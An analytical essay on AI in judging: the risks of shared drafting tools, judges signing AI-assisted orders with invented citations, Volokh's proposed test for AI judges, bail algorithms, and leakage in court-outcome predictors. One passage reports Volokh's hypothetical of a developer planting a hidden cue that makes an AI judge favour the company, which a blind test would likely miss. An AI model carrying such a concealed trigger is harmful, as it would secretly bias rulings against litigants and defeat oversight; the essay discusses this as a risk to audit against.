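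The number of courts using a tool matters because they can all repeat the same error. Suppose that 100 judges each hear 50 eviction cases a year and that none of them checks the rule on notice to tenants. If each judge has a clerk, and each clerk independently has a 1-in-20 chance of misreading the rule, then on average five judges will get it wrong, in a total of 250 cases. If all 100 judges use one tool with the same 1-in-20 chance of misreading the rule, the average is still 250 cases, but the actual number will be either zero or 5,000.

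The clerks' error is also easier to discover, because 95 courts apply the rule correctly and a lawyer who works in several of them will probably notice the difference. But once somebody finds an error in the shared tool, the vendor can correct it everywhere at once.

A draft can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. In Rodriguez's experiment, the parties disputed which legal standard applied to the free-speech claim. Merlin applied strict scrutiny, the demanding test the plaintiffs wanted, as Rodriguez had. He suspects Merlin did so simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs than the defendants. A judge who checked only whether she agreed with the draft would have found nothing wrong. A clerk could make the same mistake, but the judge could ask the clerk why the plaintiffs' standard was right and get an answer based on the law.

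### Deciding first and drafting second

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County District Attorney, has no objection to AI that saves judges time on repetitive motions, but he opposes AI-written tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often prepare before a hearing. He told the Los Angeles Times that even a clerk's proposed outcome "greatly influences" the judge's position if it comes before the judge has taken one. A Los Angeles judge, who spoke anonymously and has not used the tool, said that the AI's tentative decision becomes a "reference point" even for a judge who does not adopt it.

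Hochman's objection applies to clerks as much as to software. If he is right, judges who read a clerk's recommendation first have always given up some practical influence, and the long history of clerks does not show that judges kept control. Both he and the anonymous judge offer only professional experience as evidence, but experiments on deference, discussed later, test the same idea.

The usual reply is to change the order of work. In *The Order of Work*, Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, proposes building that order into the software. A program first checks each filing for deadlines, page limits and accurate citations, and then stops. A clerk or staff lawyer must confirm that they have read the papers and done an initial analysis before any other tool becomes available. AI can then produce timelines and a neutral memo that sets out the issues and arguments without a conclusion.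 The drafting tools unlock only after the judge, who has also reviewed the record, discusses the case with the clerk and sets a direction.

This would stop a machine's proposed outcome from reaching the judge first, but a hurried clerk could still confirm an analysis that never took place, and a memo without a conclusion would still reflect a choice of issues. Schlegel would start with limited matters because he thinks current tools are not ready for complex appeals.

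A judge who decides first and then has AI write the reasons also treats the decision as complete before the writing starts. Sometimes a judge settles on a result, tries to write out the reasons and finds that they do not support it. A tool that produces fluent reasons for either side removes that test. Re (2024) predicts in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that AI will make opinions easier to produce and often "less deliberative". Judges who leave the writing to clerks run a similar risk, but a clerk who cannot make the argument work can tell the judge. Rodriguez reduces the risk by drafting with AI only in areas he knows well.

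### Whether judges catch the mistakes

This view assumes that judges review drafts closely enough to catch mistakes. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders with errors that a careful check would have found.

Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities lawsuit involving the company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), the senator who questioned both judges, reported that defence lawyers wrote to the court three weeks later about quotations their clients denied making, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and cases whose outcomes the opinion misstated. Neals withdrew the opinion. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone and against chambers policy.

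On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order listed 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that were not in it, and cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order.

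Both judges said that their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, but that in these cases an early draft went onto the public docket by mistake. Wingate called it "a lapse in human oversight". If so, the errors got through because the review did not happen, rather than because it failed. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings, so a signature is poor evidence that a judge has checked the text.

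Wingate's second order is harder to explain as a misplaced draft. The state's lawyers pointed out errors on 22 July, and the court replaced the first order the next day. The replacement still cited an appeals court case that does not exist, even though the reported errors had given the court good reason to check.

An appeal did eventually correct the Mississippi case. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the longer-lasting injunction Wingate had issued in August 2025 and gave the case to another judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law. Wingate had maintained that the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning.

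But this took 15 months, and it depended on the state having lawyers who read the order closely. Wingate had removed the original order from public view, saying he wanted to prevent anyone from citing it, and the appeals court called itself "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached it to a later motion. Many litigants have no such help; panelists at a Stanford conference that Saxena covered described state courts where three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer.

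Such errors also occur without a clerk, or without any AI in chambers. Dechert reports that a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator he had used ChatGPT himself for research, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. In March 2026 a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking citations that the parties had supplied. The California case supports Rodriguez's point that careless copying is older than AI, but it is also evidence that judges sign things they have not checked.

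None of this shows how often review fails, because an error that a judge catches never reaches the docket. Most of the known failures are also the easiest kind to detect. Anyone can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, but a judge has to read a party's brief to notice that a summary left out the party's best argument.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to print each cited case and attach it to the final version. These checks should catch invented cases, though not a misleading choice of real ones, and they take up some of the time AI saves. Neals has put his ban on generative AI in writing. But both chambers check citations with a vendor's tool that contains AI, and Neals notes that AI features in ordinary research products are now unavoidable, so a judge who forbids AI drafting still depends on software developers to some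 extent.

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, expects careful review to become harder as the tools improve. In remarks reported in Bulgarian by *AI искове, AI съдия*, he warned that people are more inclined to accept a machine's answer when it is usually right, and that the human reviewer may gradually become a rubber stamp. He also fears that judges who no longer research, analyse and write for themselves will lose the skills they need to recognise a wrong answer.

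## Whether the decision must be made by a human at all

If judges come to approve whatever a system proposes, as Lord Sales fears, they will be signing decisions they did not make. Two groups of writers agree that a human signature is the wrong test but draw opposite conclusions. One group would let a system decide alone if its decisions were good enough. The other would reserve judging for people even if nobody could tell a machine's decisions from a judge's.

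### Volokh's test for an AI judge

*Chief Justice Robots*, which the American law professor Eugene Volokh drafted in January 2019, proposes a test of whether a program is fit to judge. Volokh called it the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and about ten ordinary performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. It doesn't have to beat the best one, because courts cannot hire only the most capable people. A program proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeals judges, while one proposed for a trial court would face an easier comparison.

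Volokh argues that a program able to write persuasive briefs could also judge. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each available result, then adopt the one a panel would find most persuasive. In an eviction case, it would write the best opinion for the landlord and the best for the tenant, then issue the more persuasive one. On questions of law, the panel would consist of retired judges, who would say which opinions persuaded them. Questions of fact need another test, since a persuasive account of events can be false. For those, Volokh would use recorded testimony from cases where the truth is known, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.

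Under Volokh's proposal, a court would first use the program as a staff attorney, with a judge reviewing each draft. If judges almost never had to change the drafts, and the program passed the test, the court would let it decide cases. Volokh calls this the "AI Promotion" and compares it to a law firm checking every brief an associate writes until she becomes a partner. He accepts that American courts would generally need a constitutional amendment first, and suggests trying the idea in private arbitration, where both sides have agreed to it.

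One argument for removing the supervising judge is that she brings human prejudices back into the decision. A tester can check a program for racial prejudice by giving it the same case twice and changing only the defendant's race, but no one can reliably do that with a judge, who would remember the first hearing.

Critics have told Volokh that a machine cannot really follow rules because it has no commitment to them. He answers with two imaginary designs. Judge Hal applies programmed legal rules, while Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. Volokh would appoint Robby if the panel found its opinions more faithful to the rules than Hal's. He applies the same test to compassion. A litigant wants a compassionate judgment, so if the panel thinks the program gives more of those than human judges do, its lack of feeling doesn't matter to him.

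In this test, a panel that has not read the whole file may find an opinion persuasive because it omits an awkward fact, and a program built to maximise persuasion might well learn to omit such facts. Retired judges have long experience of resisting advocates, as Volokh says, but in court they had an opposing lawyer to point out what was missing.

Volokh worries more about tampering. He imagines an AI company that often appears in court and orders its designers to make the program favour it whenever certain cues appear in a case. A blind test would probably miss this. If such a cue occurs in one case out of 10,000, a test of ten cases has about a 0.1% chance of including it, and a test of 1,000 cases has about a 9.5% chance. Volokh suggests auditing the code and letting the public run test cases, but he admits that people may be unable to understand how a machine-learned system works. Public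 access would also help wealthy litigants search for wording that happens to win. So even someone who cares only about results has reason to ask who built the system, though the concern is the developer's honesty more than its knowledge of law.

### Algorithms and judges on bail

No court has run Volokh's test. The closest evidence comes from bail decisions, where researchers can check predictions against whether released defendants come to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the machine's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history. They describe the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for facts she knows that are missing from the data, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε stands for noise, such as her own tiredness. Whether she predicts better than the machine depends on how much U helps her, how much ε misleads her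 and how well she uses X.

Researchers struggle to measure this because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In their 2018 study of a New York bail algorithm, described earlier, Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem by comparing judges who differed in leniency but received similar cases.

In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released and use the algorithm to select the ten with the highest predicted risk, who would be jailed instead. If seven of those ten missed court, 11 missed appearances remain among the other 80. The algorithm would then have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with four fewer missed appearances. The researchers can make this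 comparison because the lenient judge released all 90, so they know who missed court.

This method can test only decisions to jail more people than the lenient judge did. The simulated cut in jailing also requires releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their behavior from the records of similar people who were released. If the judges had seen something worrying that was not in the records, the estimate is too optimistic. The simulated cut in crime may be overestimated for the same reason, though to a lesser degree, since that policy also releases some defendants whom judges had jailed and jails others whom they had released.

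In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan tried to separate judges' errors from their private information and their preferences. A judge who releases a risky defendant may know something that the data leave out, or may dislike jailing people. Rambachan looked for patterns of decisions that neither could explain, and estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting pretrial misconduct. Because this is a minimum, the other judges may also make such errors.

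These studies compare judges with algorithms that researchers built. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, examined the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts use, with data from a randomised trial discussed later. It found that the tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and more often wrong. A court that followed them automatically would have demanded cash bail from more people who did not need it.

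The results are compatible because the tools differ. Kleinberg's algorithm combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, while the Public Safety Assessment simply adds up points. The harshness of the Assessment's recommendations may also come partly from its thresholds, which are a value choice that a court could change without changing the prediction.

Tools in use are only moderately good at ranking defendants by risk. A common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 gives the wrong person the higher score in about three out of ten such pairs. That may still be better than a given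 judge would do, but we can't tell from the AUC alone.

For people who evaluate decisions by their results, this evidence supports replacing some judges' predictions with those of some algorithms, but it doesn't support a general claim that machines predict better. It also covers only prediction, and a judge setting bail may have other aims, such as keeping a parent with a child.

### Language models and judges on questions of law

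Unlike a bail algorithm, a language model can at least produce an answer when asked what a contract means. Chicago law professor Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran have compared models with human judges on this kind of work. UChicago News' *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?* reports on Posner's April 2026 lecture about the experiments.

In one experiment, human judges and an AI considered a war crimes case in which the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant was. The defendant's character slightly influenced the human judges, although the law gave it no weight. It did not affect the AI's decisions, which followed the law. Posner calls the AI's approach "formalist", as opposed to the "realist" approach of a judge who also responds to fairness or sympathy.

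A later experiment used a choice-of-law problem, in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

Under Volokh's approach, the choice-of-law result clearly favours the machine. The war crimes result is harder to score. A panel would prefer the model if it wants judges to apply the law whoever the defendant is, but it might prefer the humans if it thinks sympathy sometimes alerts a judge to an injustice. Posner has doubts about the model's approach because studies have found that law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked whether we would want law students to be judges.

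His question is fair for hard cases but less so for routine ones, where consistency may be most of what a litigant wants. Sympathy can also be unjust, because a judge who goes easier on a likeable defendant is, by comparison, harder on an unlikeable one who did the same thing.

Experiments of this kind also leave out much of a judge's work. The researcher writes the facts in advance, so neither the judge nor the model has to decide which witness to believe or notice that a party without a lawyer has not raised a good defence. A model might do those things well, but a perfect score on choice of law is little evidence that it would.

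### Whether people would accept a machine's decision

Volokh concedes that a court may have to reject AI judges if the public will not accept them, even if the public's reasons are poor. He expects attitudes to soften. In a 1969 Harris poll, 26% of Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and 62% disapproved. In a 1978 Gallup poll, 60% approved and 28% disapproved. Opinion about an unfamiliar technology can therefore reverse within a decade, though IVF is voluntary, unlike being a defendant in court.

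Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, made a similar prediction several times in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), he told Scottish judges in April that programs would be able to decide many routine cases as reliably as people. He expected courts to use them at first only if the parties agreed, but thought agreement would become automatic once people saw how much time and money the programs saved. He suggested that younger people are less hostile to the idea than his audience was, but offered no survey evidence.

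In the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* in August, Vos (2026) pointed to eBay, which decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly about 90% of them without any human involvement. He thought courts might begin with calculations such as personal injury damages or the value of shares. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes argued entirely on paper, but a human arbitrator reviews its draft award, so the AI does not decide the case alone.

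The eBay figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a buyer who loses on eBay can still, in principle, go to court, and the sum is usually small. Vos himself regards the chance of a further challenge as the essential difference. He says a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a final judicial decision is that person's last chance to challenge it.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, predicts the opposite reaction. He thinks people will accept a defeat less readily if it seems to come from a machine (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). Lord Reed, the court's president, asked students to imagine losing a dispute over a child because an AI had decided it. He suspected they would not trust the process (Botsford, 2026, *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*).

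Vos and the two Supreme Court judges may be imagining different litigants. Their examples suggest that people's willingness to accept a machine's decision will depend on what is at stake, though none of the three has tested this. Someone who has waited two years for £3,000 in damages might gladly take a machine's answer today, while a parent who loses custody might not accept one however quickly it came.

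### The right to a human judge

Vos predicts that people will accept machine decisions, but he would not let a court impose them. Both sides would have to give fully informed consent, and Parliament would have to change the law after a careful debate. In February he said human judges "must be central to final justice decisions" affecting people's lives, according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026).

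Vos's legal argument begins with article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". He thinks an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, but acknowledges that others disagree. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights uses similar words. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, has also argued for a right to a human judge.

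Such a right would protect litigants who refuse a machine decision, but it would do less for those who accept one because they cannot wait for a human. If a human decision takes two years and a machine's takes ten minutes, a tenant facing eviction or a small business owed money may feel they have little choice. Vos recognises part of this problem, warning that courts with large backlogs may adopt machine decisions without considering whether they suit the type of case.

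He finds it hardest to separate decisions a machine makes from those it assists. He says a judge who receives 1,000 recommended decisions will inevitably approve them under pressure of time and money. Litigants would then formally have a human judge, but their right to one would be worth very little.

Sir Colin Birss, whom the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) listed as Vos's successor by late November, has set a stricter rule for English courts. Under his position statement of October 2026, AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's "reasoning, analysis or discretion". A judge must also review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). The rule about reasoning is more demanding, because a judge could satisfy the approval rule by checking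 1,000 recommendations for mistakes and approving them all, without doing any reasoning of her own.

Sumption thinks a person has to do that reasoning because a judge needs to empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", and because moral and emotional responses are part of the work. He doesn't object to AI that helps judges manage large amounts of material, especially in complex fraud cases, but he thinks they should check its output for nuance and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy.

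Posner's war crimes experiment can be read as support for Sumption, because it confirms that human judges respond emotionally to the person in front of them. It also shows that this response can affect a result when the law says it should not, so it can be read as a warning about his view too.

Sonali Chakravarti (2026), in *AI is showing up in court cases*, gives a reason that depends less on empathy. She studies juries and distinguishes the amount of doubt a person has from the kind. A program might output a 92% probability of guilt, but a juror with a doubt has to work out whether it calls for more discussion or means the evidence is too weak to convict. Chakravarti argues that the possibility of hurting an innocent person should weigh on whoever decides, and that a jury needs to exercise its own judgment to take responsibility for a verdict.

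Her argument is about criminal punishment, and it is most persuasive there. It applies much less to calculating interest on an unpaid invoice. Someone could accept everything she says about juries and still let a machine value shares, so the case for a human judge may cover only some kinds of decision.

### Afrouzi's argument about reasons

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi looks for an objection to machine judges that would hold even if machines made no mistakes. He imagines two creatures that can predict, word for word, what any human judge would write. A Martian does it by tracking every physical particle and force, and a "syntax monster" does it from statistical patterns in earlier texts. He then imagines that people give these creatures the judges' jobs.

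Suppose Tom is ordered to pay Chris ten shillings and asks why. The Martian can only say that particles were arranged so that a human judge would have printed this ruling. The monster can only say that patterns of characters in other documents made this document likely. Both answers may be true, but neither gives Tom a reason to pay. A human judge might give a bad reason, but she would at least be trying to justify the order. If she said only that she was harsh because she had missed lunch, she would fail in the same way as the monster.

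Afrouzi would let the monster replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast does not have to justify anything. By the same logic, a court may use a risk score as a forecast that a defendant has a 35% chance of missing court, but the judge must then explain why that chance justifies jail. If an outcome predictor instead output "detain" because judges usually detain similar people, it would give her no reason to offer the defendant.

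Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell raised a related objection in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviourism*. They criticised researchers who train models on past judgments to predict future ones. In their view, this treats a court as a box that turns inputs into outputs and ignores what the precedents mean. A lawyer who tells a judge that tenants lose 80% of such cases has made a prediction without giving an argument against this tenant. Volokh avoids part of the criticism because his AI judge must produce a persuasive opinion, which would require more than a bare statistic.

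Language models make Afrouzi's argument harder to apply, because they write reasons. Tom could ask one why he owes the money and learn that Chris delivered the goods and the contract set the price at ten shillings. Afrouzi's thought experiment already allows for this. The monster reproduces the human judge's text, including her reasons, but he argues that it did not reach the result because of them.

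A tester can get some evidence of whether a model's stated reasons affect its decisions. Suppose a model rules for a tenant and gives as its reason that the landlord gave ten days' notice when the law requires 14. The tester submits the same file twice more, once with the notice changed to 14 days and once with only the tenant's name changed. If the ruling changes in the first version but not the second, and this holds over many such cases, the stated reason affects the ruling. If the model still rules for the tenant after 14 days' notice and gives a different reason, its reasons do not explain its decisions. Volokh accepts that an AI's explanation may not match what happened inside it, but points out that human judges often cannot say with confidence why they believed a witness.

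Afrouzi could reply that a model that passes is still only tracking a correlation between notice periods and rulings. His objection would then rest on a claim about what it means to have a reason, which Tom could not settle by asking questions or running tests. Afrouzi stipulates that the monster can only predict text, and he thinks it would take "outrageous assumptions" to put real AI in a different position. But his own Martian could give a complete physical account of a human judge's decision, and that account would not show that she had no reasons. The objection therefore needs an explanation of why a complete statistical account of a model's decision would show that the model has none.

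His argument therefore succeeds against treating scores and outcome predictions as verdicts, but it is much less convincing against a model whose stated reasons still explain its output when a tester changes the facts.

Responsibility is a separate problem that testing the model's reasons cannot solve. A judge who gives a reason in one case has to answer for it when a lawyer quotes it to her in the next. If a vendor replaces a model between the two cases, the new version's output may contradict the old reason, and nobody at the vendor will have to explain the change in court.

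### What follows for developers who are not lawyers

For people who judge by results, a developer's legal knowledge matters only if it affects the decisions. They could accept an AI judge built by engineers without a lawyer on the team, and reject one built by retired judges if it decided cases badly. On this view, Pennsylvania's parole tool and Kleinberg's bail algorithm should be judged by how well they perform.

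Lawyers would still be needed to choose the test cases, sit on the panel and decide what counts as a good decision. In the war crimes experiment, the machine's grade depends on whether the examiner thinks sympathy should count. Whoever sets the examination would therefore take over much of the developer's practical influence. A developer could recover some of it by learning what the examiners prefer and training the system to produce it. Professor Lyria Bennett Moses, in UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* (2026), says courts should look at processes as well as outputs and outcomes before they consider AI as a decision-maker.

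People who think only humans should judge would object to a model no matter who built it. If Afrouzi is right, a model built entirely by appeals judges would have the same defect as one built by programmers. Sumption's objection would also remain, because building legal knowledge into a machine does not give it empathy.

An older view holds that expertise is what qualifies someone to judge. In *The Mayflower Lecture 2025*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) discusses AI and judicial reasoning through the ideas of Sir Edward Coke, the seventeenth-century English chief justice. Coke famously told King James I that the king could not decide cases himself, however intelligent he was, because law takes long study and experience. An engineer without legal training would fail Coke's standard, and a machine with enough legal knowledge might one day meet it. But jurors would fail it too, and Chakravarti trusts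 them to decide guilt. She values them as people who must take responsibility for the verdict.

Developers still matter to this group when they build tools that assist a judge. Under Birss's rule, the tool must leave the reasoning to the judge. A developer who understands law may know better where that reasoning begins and recognize, for example, that choosing which issue is decisive is already part of the judge's job.

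## Whether systems built without legal expertise get the law wrong

Research on outcome predictors can reveal mistakes that come from a developer's ignorance of law, because researchers usually publish how they built and tested their systems. Judges rarely see an outcome predictor, but other tools that learn from past cases are open to many of the same errors. The most common error is a basic one, found in most published systems, of "predicting" court decisions from texts that judges wrote after making them.

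### How an outcome predictor works

Suppose a research group wants to predict whether an appeal court will allow or dismiss tenants' appeals against eviction. It would normally go through six steps:

1. Collect past judgments, say 10,000 of them, from a public database.
2. Extract the facts from each judgment, either by copying the passage that describes them or by turning them into a list, such as months of unpaid rent and days of notice.
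3. Attach the outcome, "allowed" or "dismissed", as the label.
4. Set aside 2,000 cases for testing.
5. Train a model on the other 8,000. The program guesses the outcome of each case, compares its guess with the label and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, many times over.
6. Give the model the facts of the 2,000 held-out cases without their labels, and count how often its answer matches the court's.

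A model's accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the actual outcomes. Many papers also report an F1 score for each outcome. For "allowed", precision (P) is the share of the model's "allowed" predictions that were right, and recall (R) is the share of successful appeals that the model predicted would be allowed. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all outcomes.

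Newer systems often start from a language model. Developers may train the model further on labelled cases, or just give it the facts and some instructions. Either way, they still have to collect cases, extract facts, choose labels and test the system. A programmer who had never read a judgment could do all of this and get an impressive score.

### What a judgment gives away

The facts in the second step come from a document that the judge wrote after deciding the case. If the extracted text includes the sentence "we dismiss the appeal", the model only has to find that sentence to get the outcome right. A programmer can delete such sentences, but the court's reasoning may reveal the result just as clearly, for example by calling the tenant's argument hopeless.

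The judge's selection of facts is harder to clean up. Suppose the landlord gave ten days' notice when the law required 14, and the tenant had ignored three letters about the rent. A judge who rules for the tenant will probably describe the notice in detail, while one who rules for the landlord may spend a paragraph on the letters. Both accounts could be accurate, but a model can learn that a paragraph about ignored letters usually means a dismissal. A lawyer advising the tenant before the hearing doesn't have that clue, because the file contains both facts and nobody has yet decided which matters more.

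Computer scientists call this leakage, which means that the model has information during testing that it would not have in real use. To see where leakage occurs in judgments, they need to know how judges write them. A lawyer would probably have asked why the group was not using the parties' written arguments and the lower court's ruling, which exist before the appeal court decides. The group probably used published judgments because they are much easier to get.

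### Dates, base rates and old mistakes

The group could also go wrong in choosing its test cases. Suppose the judgments run from 2010 to 2024, and the country's highest court changed the rule on late notice in 2020. If the group picks the 2,000 test cases at random, the model will learn from cases decided under the new rule and then predict cases from before it, using judgments that no lawyer could have consulted at the time. A time split avoids this by training on earlier cases and testing only on later ones. The Supreme Court model by Katz's group, described earlier, followed the same principle. A lawyer might also check which version of the law each court applied, since courts often have to use the rules in force when the events took place.

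A developer who does not know how often a court dismisses appeals may also mistake 82% accuracy for a good result. If the court dismisses 80% of appeals, a program that ignores the facts and always answers "dismissed" will be right 80% of the time, so a model with 82% accuracy has learned very little. Macro F1 exposes the problem. For "dismissed", the program has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. It never finds a successful appeal, so its F1 for "allowed" is 0. Its macro F1, the average of the two, is only 0.44.

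Labels cause a deeper problem, because the third step treats every past ruling as the right answer. Suppose the court had wrongly accepted ten days' notice for years. On those cases, a model would score perfectly by repeating the court's mistake and lose marks by applying the statute correctly. That is fine for a lawyer deciding whether to settle, who wants to know what the court will do, right or wrong, but it is a serious fault in a tool that advises the court, much as counting arrests as crimes is in a risk score.

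### Medvedeva's reviews

In 2023, Masha Medvedeva, who builds AI systems and has worked in several law faculties, and McBride reviewed 171 papers in English that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) worked with information available before the decision. Discussing the results in AIhub's *Legal AI is a bit of a Wild West right now* (2024), Medvedeva said that developers "often have little understanding of the sector they're developing for".

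*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Peter Henderson and Arvind Narayanan, based its assessment of the field on this review. They concluded that most of the reviewed papers did not attempt prediction, and that the few that did were much less accurate. This did not surprise them, because case documents omit some of the context, judges interpret the same arguments differently, and a single jurisdiction may have too few cases to learn from, while its law keeps changing. McBride also observes that properly designed experiments usually score lower than the figures above 90% that enthusiasts cite.

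The reviews show that the error was common, but not that a lack of lawyers caused it. An earlier, smaller review by Medvedeva, Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols suggested that developers knew too little about their datasets and did too little to filter out the verdict. That explanation is plausible, but neither review, as Kapoor and his co-authors report it, compares teams with lawyers to teams without them. Leakage has also affected hundreds of papers in other sciences. The 7% figure, moreover, describes research papers, not products that courts have bought.

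### Newer tests of time

Some papers published since then have much better tests. *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model programs play the members of a Chinese criminal court. A "clerk" picks out the key facts, an "assistant" finds relevant statutes, and a "judge" drafts a decision. A "supervisor" then accepts the draft or returns it with comments, for up to three rounds, before a "presiding judge" gives the final answer.

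The system was tested on 8,199 real cases decided after 1 January 2025, later than the training data of the language models it used. It named the right article of law in 90.56% of cases and the right charge in 85.84%, but it put the prison term in the right range in only 45.68%.

This test does split the cases by time, which answers one of the main criticisms of the older work, but it is less demanding than it sounds. To compare results with CAIL2018, an older collection of Chinese cases, the researchers kept only the articles and charges that also appeared there. This left 67 of 99 articles and 73 of 115 charges, and removed any offence that legislators had created since the older collection. The test therefore shows how well the system handles new cases under familiar offences, but not whether it can handle a change in the law.

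*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) uses existing datasets from 2018 and 2024 and presents a language model that learns to write better searches of legal databases. A language model may have originally been trained on old judgments, a problem computer scientists call contamination. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan illustrate the danger with GPT-4, which could solve most programming contest problems that predated its training cut-off but failed on later ones.

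A search tool can give a prediction system access to judgments later than the case it is predicting, even if the system's training data stop at the right date. LegalEvolver can look up similar past cases, so a test of it is fair only if its library excludes every later judgment.

### Newer tests of base rates

Yang and colleagues dealt with base rates in LegalEvolver by drawing their 3,000 test cases evenly across charges, so a program that always answered "theft" would do very badly. Accuracy on the two datasets was 82.1% and 85.7% for the article of law, 79.4% and 84.4% for the charge, and 22.1% and 25.6% for the prison term. A balanced test measures more fairly whether the system can tell offences apart, but it overrepresents rare crimes, so the figures do not show what share of a court's ordinary cases the system would get right.

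Acquittals are a harder test of the same problem, because nearly all the cases researchers train models on end in conviction. A model can score well by always answering "guilty", which makes it useless to an innocent defendant. To measure this bias, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, assembled 3,412 South Korean judgments, 2,121 of them acquittals. They first tried an existing method that trains a model on Chinese cases rewritten to make the defendant innocent. That model predicted guilt in 82.93% of the South Korean acquittals, compared with 9.29% of rewritten cases like those it was trained on.

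Moving from Chinese to Korean cases may explain part of the difference. Jeong and Lee blame the rewritten stories, which contain obvious and implausible signs of innocence. In one, a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, supposedly to keep her from jumping off a building, then locks her in and leaves. A criminal lawyer could have warned the developers that real acquittals seldom look like this.

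Jeong and Lee's method has a language model reach a provisional finding, argue against it as a defence lawyer, and then decide again. It does this in three stages, which cover whether the act fits the offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. With one small model, the share of acquitted defendants classified as guilty fell from 84.49% to 16.69%, but the share of guilty defendants classified as innocent rose from 9.99% to 31.29%. With the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini, the share of acquitted defendants classified as guilty fell only from 59.71% to 58.46%.

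### The facts still come from judgments

All of these papers share the oldest problem, which is that a court may describe the facts to fit a decision it has already made. Liao and colleagues present a case in which a man at a barbecue stall hits a stranger with a beer bottle. Simpler systems predict a charge of intentional injury, based on the harm to the victim. VERDICT correctly predicts "picking quarrels", an offence against public order. But the description mentions a trivial conflict, chaos at the stall and a man venting his anger, which all point towards the public-order offence. A court that had already settled on that charge would have had good reason to include these details.

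The Korean cases may leak in the opposite direction. Jeong and Lee say their case descriptions reflect the prosecution's point of view. Yet one of their examples describes the victim as stronger and more aggressive by nature, and says that he attacked first and that the defendant grappled with him to restrain him. A prosecutor seeking a conviction would be unlikely to describe the events that way. The description reads more like the account of a court that had accepted self-defence, so it may have helped the method more than a real charge sheet would.

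In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) present an Indian system from February 2026 that is meant to predict whether appeals succeed. Their program extracts the appeal court's decision on each issue, adds the last sentence that announces the court's ruling, and compares the result with what the appellant wanted. Its macro F1 was 81.5% on one dataset and 80.3% on another. This could be useful for sorting finished judgments, but it cannot forecast an appeal, because it relies on findings the court has not yet made. Nair and Anish cite earlier work by other Indian researchers who restricted their models to the facts of the case.

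### Labels when judges disagree

Better tests do not show whether a past ruling was right. VERDICT stores a case as an example for later ones only if its own answer matched the court's. If the court was wrong and VERDICT gave the same answer, the system will store the error as an example of good practice.

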